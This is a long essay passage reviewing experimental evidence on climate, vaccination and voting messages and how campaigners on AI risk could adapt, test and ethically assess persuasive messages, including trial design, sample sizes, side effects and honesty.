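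Hiding a concern about extinction would be risky because many potential allies reject the argument for it. One commenter under the post calls that danger "massively overblown" and would not join a movement devoted only to it, but would join one about the harm AI is visibly doing now. The commenter might happily campaign for incident reports and then oppose a halt to AI development. If they joined a campaign about children and later discovered that its organisers had been thinking about extinction all along, they could reasonably feel used. The organisers could avoid this by saying at the start that their supporters want the same rule for different reasons, including extinction.

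## Techniques compared in the same trial, and the step from concern to action

After choosing an opening subject, campaigners still have to decide how to present it. They could frighten people, quote experts, ask their audience to imagine the future or show that collective action works. Researchers have mostly tested these techniques one at a time, and many measured only what people believed or felt. Some larger trials have compared many techniques at once, and a few measured what people did afterwards.

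### Why separate trials can't be ranked

The dialogues in which GPT-4 Turbo argued with believers in conspiracy theories had an effect of *d* = 1.15 in their first trial, while deep canvassing changed attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. Differences in recruitment, timing and what was measured could each explain the gap, so it doesn't show that a chatbot is 14 times as persuasive as a canvasser. The people who talked to the chatbot had signed up for a paid online study and answered questions straight afterwards. The canvassed voters had opened the door to a stranger, and the effect was still there months later. The chatbot team measured belief in a factual claim, and the canvassing team measured attitudes to a group of people.

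A megastudy randomly assigns people to many techniques within one trial and compares them all with the same control group on the same outcomes. Duckworth and Milkman (2022) write in *A guide to megastudies* that this design also reduces publication bias, because researchers report the messages that fail alongside those that succeed.

The top-scoring message in a megastudy usually looks more effective than it is. Suppose eleven messages all truly raise support by 2 points, and chance typically shifts each result by 1 point. The top scorer will then seem to raise support by about 3.6 points on average. Duckworth and Milkman call this the winner's curse and recommend adjusting the top result downwards. They also point out that researchers can randomise text messages and payments far more easily than laws. A megastudy normally includes only one version of each technique, so a good technique can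 do poorly because that version was badly written.

### Eleven climate messages in 63 countries

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) report the largest comparison of climate messages. They asked researchers around the world to propose interventions lasting about five minutes or less, chose eleven, and tested them on 59,440 people. The control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

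Some interventions were short texts, such as a statement that 99% of climate scientists agree or an appeal to patriotism. Others gave participants a task. In one, participants read about recent disasters in their own region and then described how climate change would affect their family and community. In another, they wrote a letter to a child who would read it as an adult in 2055.

| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | Best intervention | Gain over the control group |
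|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Four statements, such as that climate change is a serious threat, rated from 0 to 100 | Making climate change feel close, through local disasters | 2.3 points |
| Policy support | Nine policies, including carbon taxes, rated from 0 to 100 | The letter to a future adult | 2.6 points |
| Sharing information | Willingness to share a post about eating less meat and dairy | A frightening account of the consequences | 12.1 percentage points |
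| Effort | Pages of a tedious number-spotting task, each of which paid for a real tree | None | None |

Telling people how many of their compatriots consider climate change an emergency did not increase belief, policy support or sharing. Four interventions seemed to reduce tree planting: the local disasters, the frightening account, the letter, and an invitation to work with others. Those were also the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people had spent, five of the other interventions appeared to increase tree planting. But slow readers may differ from fast readers in other ways, so the adjusted results are not conclusive.

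The frightening account made even people who doubted climate change more willing to share information, but it lowered support for policy among people whose belief in climate change was low or moderate. An AI campaigner who judged a frightening video by its shares could therefore miss a loss of policy support among the people she most wanted to persuade.

The gains in belief and policy support are small partly because participants started with high scores, about 86 out of 100 for belief and 72 for policy support. Fewer people accept that AI could cause extinction, which leaves more room for a message to work. Another flaw in the trial is that Vlasceanu and colleagues excluded 29% of those who completed it for failing attention checks or the demonstration of the number task. One of the checks came after the climate material, so the results may exclude people whom an intervention bored or upset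 enough to make them careless.

The paper also advertises a web tool that shows which message worked best in each country. It reports, for example, that the consensus message raised policy support by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. The Romanian sample had 411 people, or about 34 for each version, so the 9% rise could easily be due to chance. Dividing a trial into many small groups also makes it likely that some message will appear to work well in one of them by chance.

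### What climate messages achieve in the United States

Jan Voelkel, Robb Willer and colleagues later tested the ten most-cited climate messages on 13,544 Americans in a megastudy. Six of the messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. The effects differed little between Democrats and Republicans, and no message significantly increased donations to an environmental cause.

Those numbers are close to what Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021) found in *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States*, a meta-analysis of 76 experiments with 76,033 participants. Messages meant to strengthen concern about the climate had an average effect of 0.08 (measured as Hedges' *g*, which is *d* corrected for small samples). At that size, the average person who received a message scored higher than about 53% of the control group. The effect was 0.12 on the belief that climate change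 is happening, 0.10 on the belief that humans cause it, 0.08 on worry and 0.01 on support for policy.

The messages had almost no effect on policy support, which is usually what campaigners want most. Rode and colleagues suggest that this is because supporting a policy means accepting some sacrifice, and because many of the messages never mentioned a policy. A message about AI might fail for the second reason if it explains the danger but leaves readers to work out the remedy.

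No technique could be shown to beat the others. Appeals to emotion (0.17), religion (0.14) and closeness (0.13) appeared to have the largest effects, but each was tested in only four to six samples. Consensus messages had an effect of 0.09 across 20 samples. A trial needs about 2,450 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.08 reliably, and even more to tell two such messages apart.

Messages meant to make people doubt climate change had an average effect of −0.29, more than three times the size of the effect of messages supporting belief in it. Fewer experiments tested the doubt-raising messages, and beliefs that start high have more room to fall. People may also welcome news that a danger is exaggerated. If people respond to messages about AI in the same way, one reassuring article from a well-known researcher could cancel the effect of several warnings. That would be a problem for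 campaigners, but the public would be better informed if the researcher is right.

### Which messages get people to act

Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*, tried to get past attitudes. They gave 31,324 Americans one of 17 climate interventions or a video about tying knots. Participants could then sign up for a newsletter, sign a petition, donate, promise to attend a march, or write to their representative. The researchers delivered the letters. They combined these actions and promises into scores:

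| Outcome | Best intervention | Gain, in percentage points | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising public awareness | Examples of successful collective action, with the emotional rewards of taking part | 10 | 0.30 |
| Political advocacy | The same | 6 | 0.16 |
| Donating, or moving money out of fossil fuels | An appeal to keep America's natural places pure and sacred | 6 | 0.21 |
| Flying less and eating less beef | Correcting people's beliefs about what climate change costs them | 6 | 0.26 |

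The first intervention described how the Sunrise Movement, an activist group, helped win a climate law, and told people that acting would make them happier and connect them with others. In follow-up experiments, neither half of the message worked as well alone. A different intervention paired fear with possible solutions, as Witte's model recommends, and did less well than the first. This suggests that campaigners should test an encouraging message alongside a frightening one, though it doesn't refute the model, because the two texts differed in many other ways.

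Several popular ideas failed. Reminding people that climate policy would bring jobs and cleaner air did not increase any kind of action, nor did stressing America's responsibility for past emissions. The letter to a future adult had raised policy support in the 63-country trial but did not increase political advocacy in this trial. The appeal to purity was one of the few interventions that affected Republicans, and it raised their financial advocacy by 7 points.

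The scores combine real actions with promises, which are easy to make. For AI campaigners, the most useful outcome is the letter to a representative. In the control group, 41% of people wrote one. The most effective intervention, a message that protecting nature was patriotic, multiplied the odds of writing by 1.27, which would raise 41% to about 47%. Some participants wrote against climate action, but excluding them changed the result little.

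Only 19% of the control group said they had signed the petition, which normally takes less effort than writing a letter. Perhaps more people wrote letters because they could do it inside the survey and the researchers handled delivery. Goldwert and colleagues also found that people did less in response to later requests. A campaign that wants calls to legislators should therefore ask for those first, before newsletter sign-ups and donations.

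These participants were taking a paid survey and had the form in front of them. Outside a survey, far fewer than 41% of people will write to a politician about anything. Dropout rates also differed between groups, and the weaker results did not hold under every correction for this.

### Reminders for people who are already willing

The most reliable evidence about behaviour comes from vaccination, because clinics and pharmacies record who gets vaccinated. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2021) sent 19 sets of text messages to patients of two American health systems who had an upcoming doctor's appointment. About 42% of patients who got no extra message had a flu vaccination. The texts raised that by about 2 percentage points on average. The most effective set, which twice reminded patients that a flu shot was "reserved for you", raised it by 4.6 points.

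Milkman's team then tested 22 sets of messages on nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy customers. Duckworth and Milkman report that every set worked better than sending no message, and that repeated messages worked better than single ones. On average, the messages raised vaccination rates by 2 percentage points over three months. The most effective set told customers that a vaccine was "waiting for you", which neither experts nor the public had predicted would work best.

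The "reserved for you" wording may matter less than its fame suggests. *Effects of Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders on Receipt of an Influenza Vaccination* (Buttenheim, Milkman and colleagues, 2022) compared a text using that wording with a plain one saying that flu shots were available. Among 11,188 patients, the "reserved" text increased vaccination compared with no message but was not significantly better than the plain text, so much of the benefit probably comes from the reminder.

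A reminder works because it asks people to do one specific thing, at a known place and time, that they don't object to. It doesn't give them a new reason to do it. Hengchen Dai and colleagues (2021) showed this in a trial of COVID-19 vaccination reminders at the University of California, Los Angeles. A text with a booking link raised vaccination by 3.6 percentage points, and adding a video that tried to answer people's doubts about the vaccine had no further effect. When the researchers described the messages to people online and asked about their intentions, the results followed a different pattern, so a survey would have misled them about what worked.

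Some reminders only make people act sooner. Patel, Fogel and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Text Message Reminders and Vaccine Reservations*, sent employees of a health system a reserved date for vaccination. After two weeks, compliance with the employer's policy was 4.9 percentage points higher in this group than in the control group. After four weeks, close to the deadline, there was no significant difference. Getting people to act sooner is valuable when a vote on a bill is days away, but it would add little to a petition that stays open for a year.

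### Preparing for earthquakes and floods

Vaccination differs from AI risk in that flu comes every winter. People who prepare for an earthquake or a flood must act now against something that may not happen for decades, and worry alone doesn't seem to make them prepare. In a 2012 review of flood surveys, Philip Bubeck, Wouter Botzen and Jeroen Aerts found that people who thought the risk was high were often no better prepared than others. People's beliefs about whether a measure would work, and whether they could carry it out, predicted preparation better.

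Michele Wood, Dennis Mileti and colleagues (2012) came to a similar conclusion from a national survey of American households. People had prepared more if they had received advice about what to do from many sources and had seen others preparing. Wood and her colleagues therefore recommended talking about the actions more than the risk. Their evidence is a correlation, and people who have just bought emergency supplies may remember the advice better. But Helene Joffe and colleagues (2019) tested practical workshops on home safety in Seattle and Izmir, Turkey, and preparedness improved in both cities.

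Campaigners on AI risk can copy the share of the message that earthquake campaigns give to the remedy, though not the remedies themselves, such as fixing a bookcase to the wall. A leaflet for readers who are already worried should give more space to what they can do than to the danger, rather than five paragraphs on the danger and one line on "contacting your representative".

### Plans and the example of others

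Many people who intend to act never do. A planning prompt asks them to decide when and how they will. Milkman and colleagues (2011) tested two such prompts on employees who could get a free flu shot at work. About 33% of those who received an ordinary letter were vaccinated. A letter with a space to write the date and time raised this by 4.2 percentage points. A space for the date alone raised it by 1.5 points, which could be due to chance.

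David Nickerson and Todd Rogers (2010) tried the same idea by telephone before the 2008 Democratic primary in Pennsylvania. Some callers only encouraged people to vote. Others also asked what time they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. The questions raised turnout by about 4 percentage points among people the callers reached. Nearly all of the effect was among people who were their household's only eligible voter, perhaps because couples and families already make such plans together.

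Social norms are what people think others do or approve of, and the evidence on using them is mixed. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* describes one trial in which emails about what others were doing increased vaccination appointments by about 3.5 percentage points. It also describes a Swedish trial in which a $24 payment raised vaccination by 4.2 points, while messages that relied on people's social networks had no detectable effect.

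Norms have their largest effects when other people are watching. Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer (2008) sent Michigan voters letters that showed which members of their household and which neighbours had voted in the past, and promised an updated list after the election. Turnout was 8 percentage points higher than among people who got no letter. Many recipients would consider such a letter intrusive, and a campaign about AI would have no public record of who has called a politician.

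An AI campaigner also has to tell the truth about the norm. If only a dozen people in a district have called, advertising the number might discourage others from calling. She could say that calls are increasing, if they are, but the evidence that this works is weak. Goldwert and colleagues told Americans that anger about climate inaction was growing, but the apparent effect on financial advocacy was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

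### Contacting a legislator about AI

For AI risk, the closest equivalent to getting a flu shot is probably calling or writing to a legislator about a particular bill. It takes a few minutes, has a deadline, and has some evidence behind it. In an experiment published in 2015, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole arranged for constituents to call randomly chosen Michigan legislators about a school anti-bullying bill. The calls increased a legislator's chance of voting for the bill by about 12 percentage points. But few people defend bullying, and votes on an AI bill that technology companies oppose would be harder to influence.

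A campaign could apply the vaccination research by texting supporters their representative's phone number, two sentences they might say, and a question about what time they will call. It could send a second text the next morning. "Reserved for you" would be untrue of an ordinary phone call, but the campaign could book ten-minute slots with the representative's staff and offer one to each supporter.

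Trials of AI risk messages have mostly measured concern, policy views and stated willingness to act. The best evidence on action therefore comes from the climate letters and the British trials in which AI models got people to sign petitions, where help with planning worked better than information. Both suggest using separate messages for the unconvinced, who need to hear a case, and the convinced, who only need a reminder. Making the case will probably change few minds. The effect of a reminder depends on how many willing people the campaign can reach, and for AI that number may still be small. A gain of 2 percentage points means 14,000 more vaccinations among 700,000 pharmacy customers, but only 100 more calls among 5,000 supporters.

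### How quickly the effects fade

Vlasceanu and colleagues did not follow up participants in the 63-country trial, so it can't show whether the effects lasted. Goldwert and colleagues invited their participants back after two weeks, but only about a quarter returned, and the groups no longer differed detectably. The effects may have disappeared, or the follow-up may have been too small to detect them.

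Elsewhere, effects fade at very different speeds. In 2006 Gerber and other colleagues randomly varied when and where television advertisements for the governor of Texas ran. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but most of the effect was gone within about a week. The effects of newspaper opinion articles lasted longer. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018) found that reading one shifted views on its subject by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that an effect remained a month later. This may be because an article gives people reasons they can remember, while a 30-second advertisement mostly leaves an impression.

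Opposing messages can make a message's effect fade faster. Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2022) showed Americans news articles about climate science over several rounds of a survey. The articles made readers' beliefs more accurate at first, but the gains faded between rounds, and opinion articles by sceptics also reduced them.

Habits also fade. Milkman and colleagues (2021) tested 54 four-week programmes on more than 61,000 members of an American gym chain. Nearly half of the programmes increased gym visits during the four weeks, but only 8% had a measurable effect afterwards.

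Repeating a message helps, at least when the repetition continues for long enough. The American company Opower mailed households regular reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Hunt Allcott and Todd Rogers (2014) found that people cut back after each of the first reports and then relapsed, but the relapses became smaller over time. When the reports stopped after two years, the savings shrank by only 10% to 20% a year, presumably because some households had bought better appliances or formed new habits by then. For single acts, a second message adds less than the first. In the Los Angeles trial, the first reminder raised vaccination by 3.6 percentage points, and a second reminder a week later raised it by another 1.1.

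It matters less that a message's effect fades if the message leads people to do something they can't undo. Someone who is vaccinated stays vaccinated, and a legislator still has a constituent's letter even if the writer forgets about AI the following week. A campaign for one vote can therefore concentrate its messages in the days before that vote, while a campaign that needs voters to care about AI for ten years has to fund messages throughout.

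| Technique | Best evidence | Typical effect | Durability | Outcome moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making the danger feel close | Vlasceanu and colleagues | 2.3 points out of 100 | Not measured | Belief |
| Letter to a future adult | Vlasceanu and colleagues | 2.6 points out of 100 | Not measured | Policy support |
| Frightening account | Vlasceanu and colleagues | 12 percentage points | Not measured | Willingness to share information |
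| Consensus message | Rode and colleagues | *g* = 0.09 | Not reported | Climate attitudes in general |
| Successful collective action and its emotional rewards | Goldwert and colleagues | 6 percentage points | Not detectable after two weeks, in a small follow-up | Political advocacy, partly promises |
| Patriotic appeal | Goldwert and colleagues | About 6 percentage points | A single act | Letters to representatives |
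| Text reminder | Milkman's two flu megastudies | 2 percentage points on average | A single act | Vaccination |
| Planning prompt with date and time | Milkman and colleagues (2011) | 4 percentage points | A single act | Vaccination |
| Showing neighbours who voted | Gerber, Green and Larimer | 8 percentage points | Measured at one election | Voting |
| Repeated comparison with neighbours | Allcott and Rogers | About 2% less energy | Shrinks by 10% to 20% a year once reports stop | Household energy use |

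## Testing an adapted message and checking it for harm

A technique that worked for climate change or vaccination may not work for AI. A campaigner who adapts one needs to find out what her audience already believes before she writes the message, and then test whether it works on that audience and whether it does any harm.

### Finding out what people need to know

In *Risk Communication* (2002), Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman explain how to do this with the mental models approach. A mental model is the mixture of facts, mistakes and values that someone uses to think about a danger. For AI, the steps would look like this:

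1. Map what experts think, as a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. One arrow might run from competition between companies to shorter safety tests, and another from shorter tests to the release of a dangerous system.
2. Interview members of the audience, with open questions that don't suggest an answer. Twenty or thirty interviews usually bring up most of the common beliefs.
3. Send a questionnaire to a larger sample to find out how common each belief is.
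4. Write for the gaps. Morgan and colleagues advise communicators to concentrate on what people need to know and don't already.
5. Test the draft on new readers, revise it and test it again.

Interviews can turn up mistakes that no expert would think to correct. When researchers asked Americans about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, some thought it would contaminate a home permanently, but it decays within weeks and ventilation removes it. Someone who believes the contamination is permanent has no reason to test for it. People may have similar mistaken beliefs about AI, for instance that a system would have to hate humans to harm them. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff (2023), in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, add that people overestimate how well they understand one another, especially when their backgrounds differ. AI researchers who write for the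 public should expect to make this mistake.

The first step, drawing the experts' model, is the hardest to adapt. According to *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, the method assumes that this model is more accurate than the public's. That assumption is reasonable for radon, but experts on AI disagree about which causal links belong in the diagram. If only worried researchers draw it, every sceptical opinion in the interviews will look like a gap in knowledge. Sceptics should help to draw it, and the message should present the disputed links as disputed.

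The same review, which covers studies up to February 2014, found more than 100 papers that used the approach. Only 12 of them tested a finished message, and only five of those 12 reported assigning people at random. All 12 reported some benefit, usually in knowledge. But the researchers often wrote the knowledge quiz themselves, and a quiz on facts that appear only in their own leaflet gives that leaflet an unfair advantage.

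Knowledge can also be the wrong thing to measure. In one of the trials, young women who watched a video about sexual health didn't learn significantly more than those given written material. But the women given written material were twice as likely to be diagnosed with a sexually transmitted disease in the following six months. Nuclear power in spacecraft is closer to AI than sexual health is, because individuals can do little about it. In a study of that topic, a brochure based on mental models affected attitudes no more than the alternatives did.

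### Designing the trial

Once the campaigner has a draft, she should randomly assign people to read either it or something else. To test whether her message works at all, she should use an unrelated text as the control. If she also wants to know whether it is better than her current leaflet, she needs a group that reads that leaflet.

She should choose the campaign's goal as her one main outcome. If she wants people to call their representatives, she should count calls. Because many effects fade, she should also question everyone again after several weeks, including people who ignored the message.

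Before collecting any data, she should preregister the trial by publishing a dated plan that names the main outcome, the number of participants and the analysis. Otherwise she could easily measure 20 outcomes and report only the one that worked. If the outcomes are independent and the message affects none of them, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will look significant.

The number of people she needs in each group is

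*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the smallest effect she wants to be able to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which means that if the true effect is *d*, four trials in five will detect it.

| Effect size (*d*) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 60 |
| 0.2 | About 390 |
| 0.1 | About 1,570 |
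| 0.05 | About 6,270 |

Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people a trial needs. Most messages in this field have effect sizes of 0.2 or less, so a trial with 50 people in each group will usually miss them. If such a trial does find a statistically significant effect, its estimate is probably too large. Small changes in behaviour need even larger trials. Detecting a rise from 41% to 43% in the share of people who write to a representative would require about 9,500 people in each group.

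These numbers count only people who finish the trial. If only a quarter return for the follow-up, as in Goldwert and colleagues' climate megastudy, she has to start with about 1,570 people in each group to end up with 390. She will need more if she wants greater certainty. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) aimed for about 820 people per message, roughly twice the usual 390, because they wanted 95% power to detect a *d* of 0.2 and used a stricter test to account for comparing three messages.

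### What a pilot without a control can't show

Noah Wilson's pilot study in *Effective AI Outreach* shows why the control group matters. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts about catastrophic risks from AI, then asked whether reading it had changed their concern. 79% said they were more concerned, and 81% were more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concludes that public opinion on AI risk is highly responsive to such texts.

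Wilson's study can't show that the reading raised participants' concern. He didn't measure their concern beforehand, and he had no comparison group that read an unrelated text. Of the five possible answers, one was for less concern, one for no change and three for more concern, so someone answering at random would have reported an increase 60% of the time. Twenty of the participants were his friends and family, whom he thanks for putting up with months of talk about AI.

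Asking people how much a message changed their concern about AI is unreliable. Matthew Graham and Alexander Coppock (2021) showed that when surveys ask people how something changed their opinion, many report what their opinion is instead. Someone who was already very worried about AI might therefore answer "much more concerned" after reading a text that had not changed their concern.

Readers of a story about gradually losing control of AI reported the largest increase, but differences between the texts at least this large would occur about 18% of the time by chance. Wilson also cites Cohen's *f* as evidence that the texts moderately affected concern. Cohen's *f* measures how much the four texts' averages differ, so it can't show how much any of the texts changed people's minds.

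A better study would still have been inexpensive. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 participants from Prolific, or about $1.57 each. At that price, a trial with 390 people reading one of his texts and 390 reading something unrelated would cost about $1,200. A longer survey would cost more.

### Why people's favourite message may not be the best

Campaigners often ask people which of several drafts they find most persuasive. Daniel O'Keefe checked this method against 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both perceived and actual persuasiveness. The message with the higher rating was the more effective one in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance.

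Other research seems to contradict him. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, reports a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of a message and their attitudes afterwards. O'Keefe replies that such correlations compare people, while a campaigner needs to compare messages. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that equal numbers of worried and unworried people see one of two advertisements for a petition about AI:

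| | Average rating out of 10 | Share who sign |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement A, worried people | 9 | 40% |
| Advertisement A, unworried people | 5 | 10% |
| Advertisement B, worried people | 8 | 50% |
| Advertisement B, unworried people | 4 | 20% |

People who rate an advertisement highly are more likely to sign, because worried people do both. But advertisement A gets a higher average rating than the other advertisement (7 against 6) and fewer signatures (25% against 35%), so a campaigner who relied on the ratings would choose the wrong one.

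This is a serious problem for preference tests such as the Seismic Foundation's ranking of messages about jobs, children and extinction. A ranking can help shorten a long list, and interviews about the drafts can reveal confusing sentences, but choosing the winner requires a randomised trial. Ratings may be more useful for finding receptive people, since those who rate a message highly may already be close to acting.

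A campaigner who can't observe behaviour can test messages by measuring attitudes in randomly assigned groups. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* reports that, across 317 studies, differences between messages were very similar whether measured by attitudes, intentions or behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that changing opinions and getting signatures took different approaches, so a campaign that wants signatures should count them if it can.

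### Harms to measure

A message can succeed on its main outcome and still do harm. Simpson cites a warning by Gerard Hastings and colleagues that frightening anti-smoking advertisements may cause "collateral damage" among non-smokers, who also see them but have nothing to quit. Most people who see a warning about AI are in a similar position. At least four kinds of harm are worth measuring.

The most obvious harm to check for is anxiety and fatalism. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. More than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives, and 56% agreed that humanity was doomed. A survey can't show whether campaigns caused this, since heatwaves and government inaction could have the same effect. People can become more helpless and more willing to act at the same time, as they did after *The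 Day After*, so a trial should measure anxiety, hopelessness and willingness to act separately, both right after the message and some weeks later.

Partisan sorting is harder to detect in a single trial, because it depends on who takes up the message. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) found that scepticism about climate change, including among Republicans, rose after news coverage carried more statements by leading Democrats. Their experiment also supported the idea that people react against the other party's leaders. In a trial, researchers can compare the message's effects on supporters of each party and ask participants which party they now associate with the issue. Comparing the parties requires a large sample, because detecting a difference between them as large as the average effect takes about four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself.

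Campaigners may also lose trust if their predictions fail. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms, presumably because residents had stopped taking warnings seriously. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe and found that the dates of 48 had already passed. Nobody would be left to credit a correct forecast of extinction, so the public will only ever see such forecasts fail. A researcher could show people a dated forecast, tell a random half that an earlier forecast by the same person had failed, and measure how much each group trusts the next warning.

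A warning that AI could become immensely powerful may make people want to build it. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb, and the letter helped start the American programme. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind find funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, and other people might have founded similar companies anyway. But researchers running a trial could easily ask readers whether their country should build powerful AI faster, and whether they would invest in or work for an AI company.

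Before testing a message, the campaigner should decide how much harm would make her withdraw it, and recruit enough participants to detect that much harm. If 50 people read a frightening text and show no statistically significant increase in hopelessness, the text could still be making many readers despair.

### Informing people or persuading them

Even a message that works and has no bad side effects may be an illegitimate way to influence people. Fischhoff and many other researchers think risk communication should help people make their own decisions. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin, who apply the mental models approach to climate change, cite him when they say it is an ethical requirement to give people relevant science in a form they can use. On this view, a message about AI succeeds if readers understand the evidence, even if they then oppose every law the campaigner wants.

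Warren and Duckett (2026), in *Risk Perception and Communication, Plugged-In*, complain that officials still often use risk communication to "correct" the public or persuade it to accept decisions already made. They want communicators to involve the public from the start, but accept that persuasion may sometimes be justified if there is a clear ethical reason. They also repeat Fischhoff's warning against using communication to hide that people are getting a bad deal. This warning applies both to campaigners and to AI companies that reassure people about risks they never agreed to take.

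Brown (2024), in *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, objects to persuasion that looks like information. She imagines an anti-smoking leaflet that says how much smokers cost the health service and lists other things the money could buy, such as school meals. Readers may wrongly conclude that the savings would go to schools. A leaflet called "The facts about AI" would have the same fault if it quoted only the most worried experts. Her objection has less force against a protest placard, because nobody expects one to be neutral.

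Yampolskiy treats much of the doubt about AI risk as an error to correct, compares it to climate change denial, and wants people to call it out. He defines denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, but surveys of researchers show no such consensus about extinction. He also admits that the evidence is weaker for future systems than for existing ones, so he calls doubts about future systems scepticism rather than denial. Baum's approach, which also corrects people who exaggerate the risk, is easier to defend while the question is open.

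Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who favours light regulation, warned in 2013 of the opposite danger, "technopanics", in which people respond to a new technology with exaggerated fear. He argued that such panics make people distrust one another and their institutions, distract them from more serious risks and lead to calls for harmful controls. Friends and relatives who discussed AI with Wilson raised a similar objection, that people had always predicted disaster from new technology and been wrong.

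Earlier false alarms are a reason to demand good evidence, but they can't prove this alarm is false. Simpson considers an appeal to fear fallacious when the level of fear doesn't match the truth of the claim. Thierer and Yampolskiy could both accept that rule and still disagree about every advertisement, because they disagree about how big the danger is.

Campaigners can also reply that silence misleads people. If researchers who think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe say nothing, the public may assume that they see no danger. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff warn that scientists who merely admit their ignorance may leave room for people who spread misinformation. Yampolskiy reports that some senior researchers contacted the people who wrote a paper on deliberately malevolent AI, worried about its effect on research funding. Concern about funding is a poor reason to keep the public uninformed.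 The argument against silence shows that researchers should speak, but it doesn't entitle them to leave out the evidence on the other side.

### What honesty costs

Kerr and colleagues tested persuasive official texts against versions rewritten to give benefits and risks, uncertainties, the quality of the evidence and corrections of likely misunderstandings. In the first experiment, with 1,959 British adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine, people trusted the original and rewritten texts about equally and were equally willing to get vaccinated after reading either.

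In the second experiment, 1,034 people read about a proposed nuclear power plant. Readers trusted the balanced text slightly more than the persuasive one (*d* = 0.17), but those given the persuasive text supported the plant more. The experiment had no control group that read neither text, so the persuasive text may have raised support, the balanced one may have lowered it, or both. In each experiment, people who started out neutral or opposed trusted the balanced text more.

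The second experiment is the better guide because building a nuclear plant, like regulating AI, is a public decision. It suggests that a campaign that is honest about the uncertainties could lose some support but gain some trust among doubters. That may be worthwhile for a campaign that expects to make its case for ten years, but one facing a vote next week will be tempted to play down the uncertainties.

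A message that gives a probability should include its source, the period it covers, how much others disagree, and what the number is based on. When nobody has measured anything, "researchers guessed" is more accurate than "research shows".

The message should identify who wrote it and who paid for it. A chatbot should tell people that it is a chatbot and what it is trying to persuade them of.

The most demanding check is whether the technique would still work if the audience knew about it. A text reminder passes because supporters know why they are getting it. A message fails if it quotes a survey's mean because the median sounds less frightening, since readers would feel tricked if they learned the reason.

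In a trial, a campaigner can explain the technique behind a message to a random half of the readers and test whether the message still works on them. George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) did something similar with people filling in instructions for their medical care at the end of life. The form had one option already selected, and this default still influenced people's choices after the researchers told them about it. If a message about AI risk loses its effect once readers know how it works, the campaigner should stop using it.
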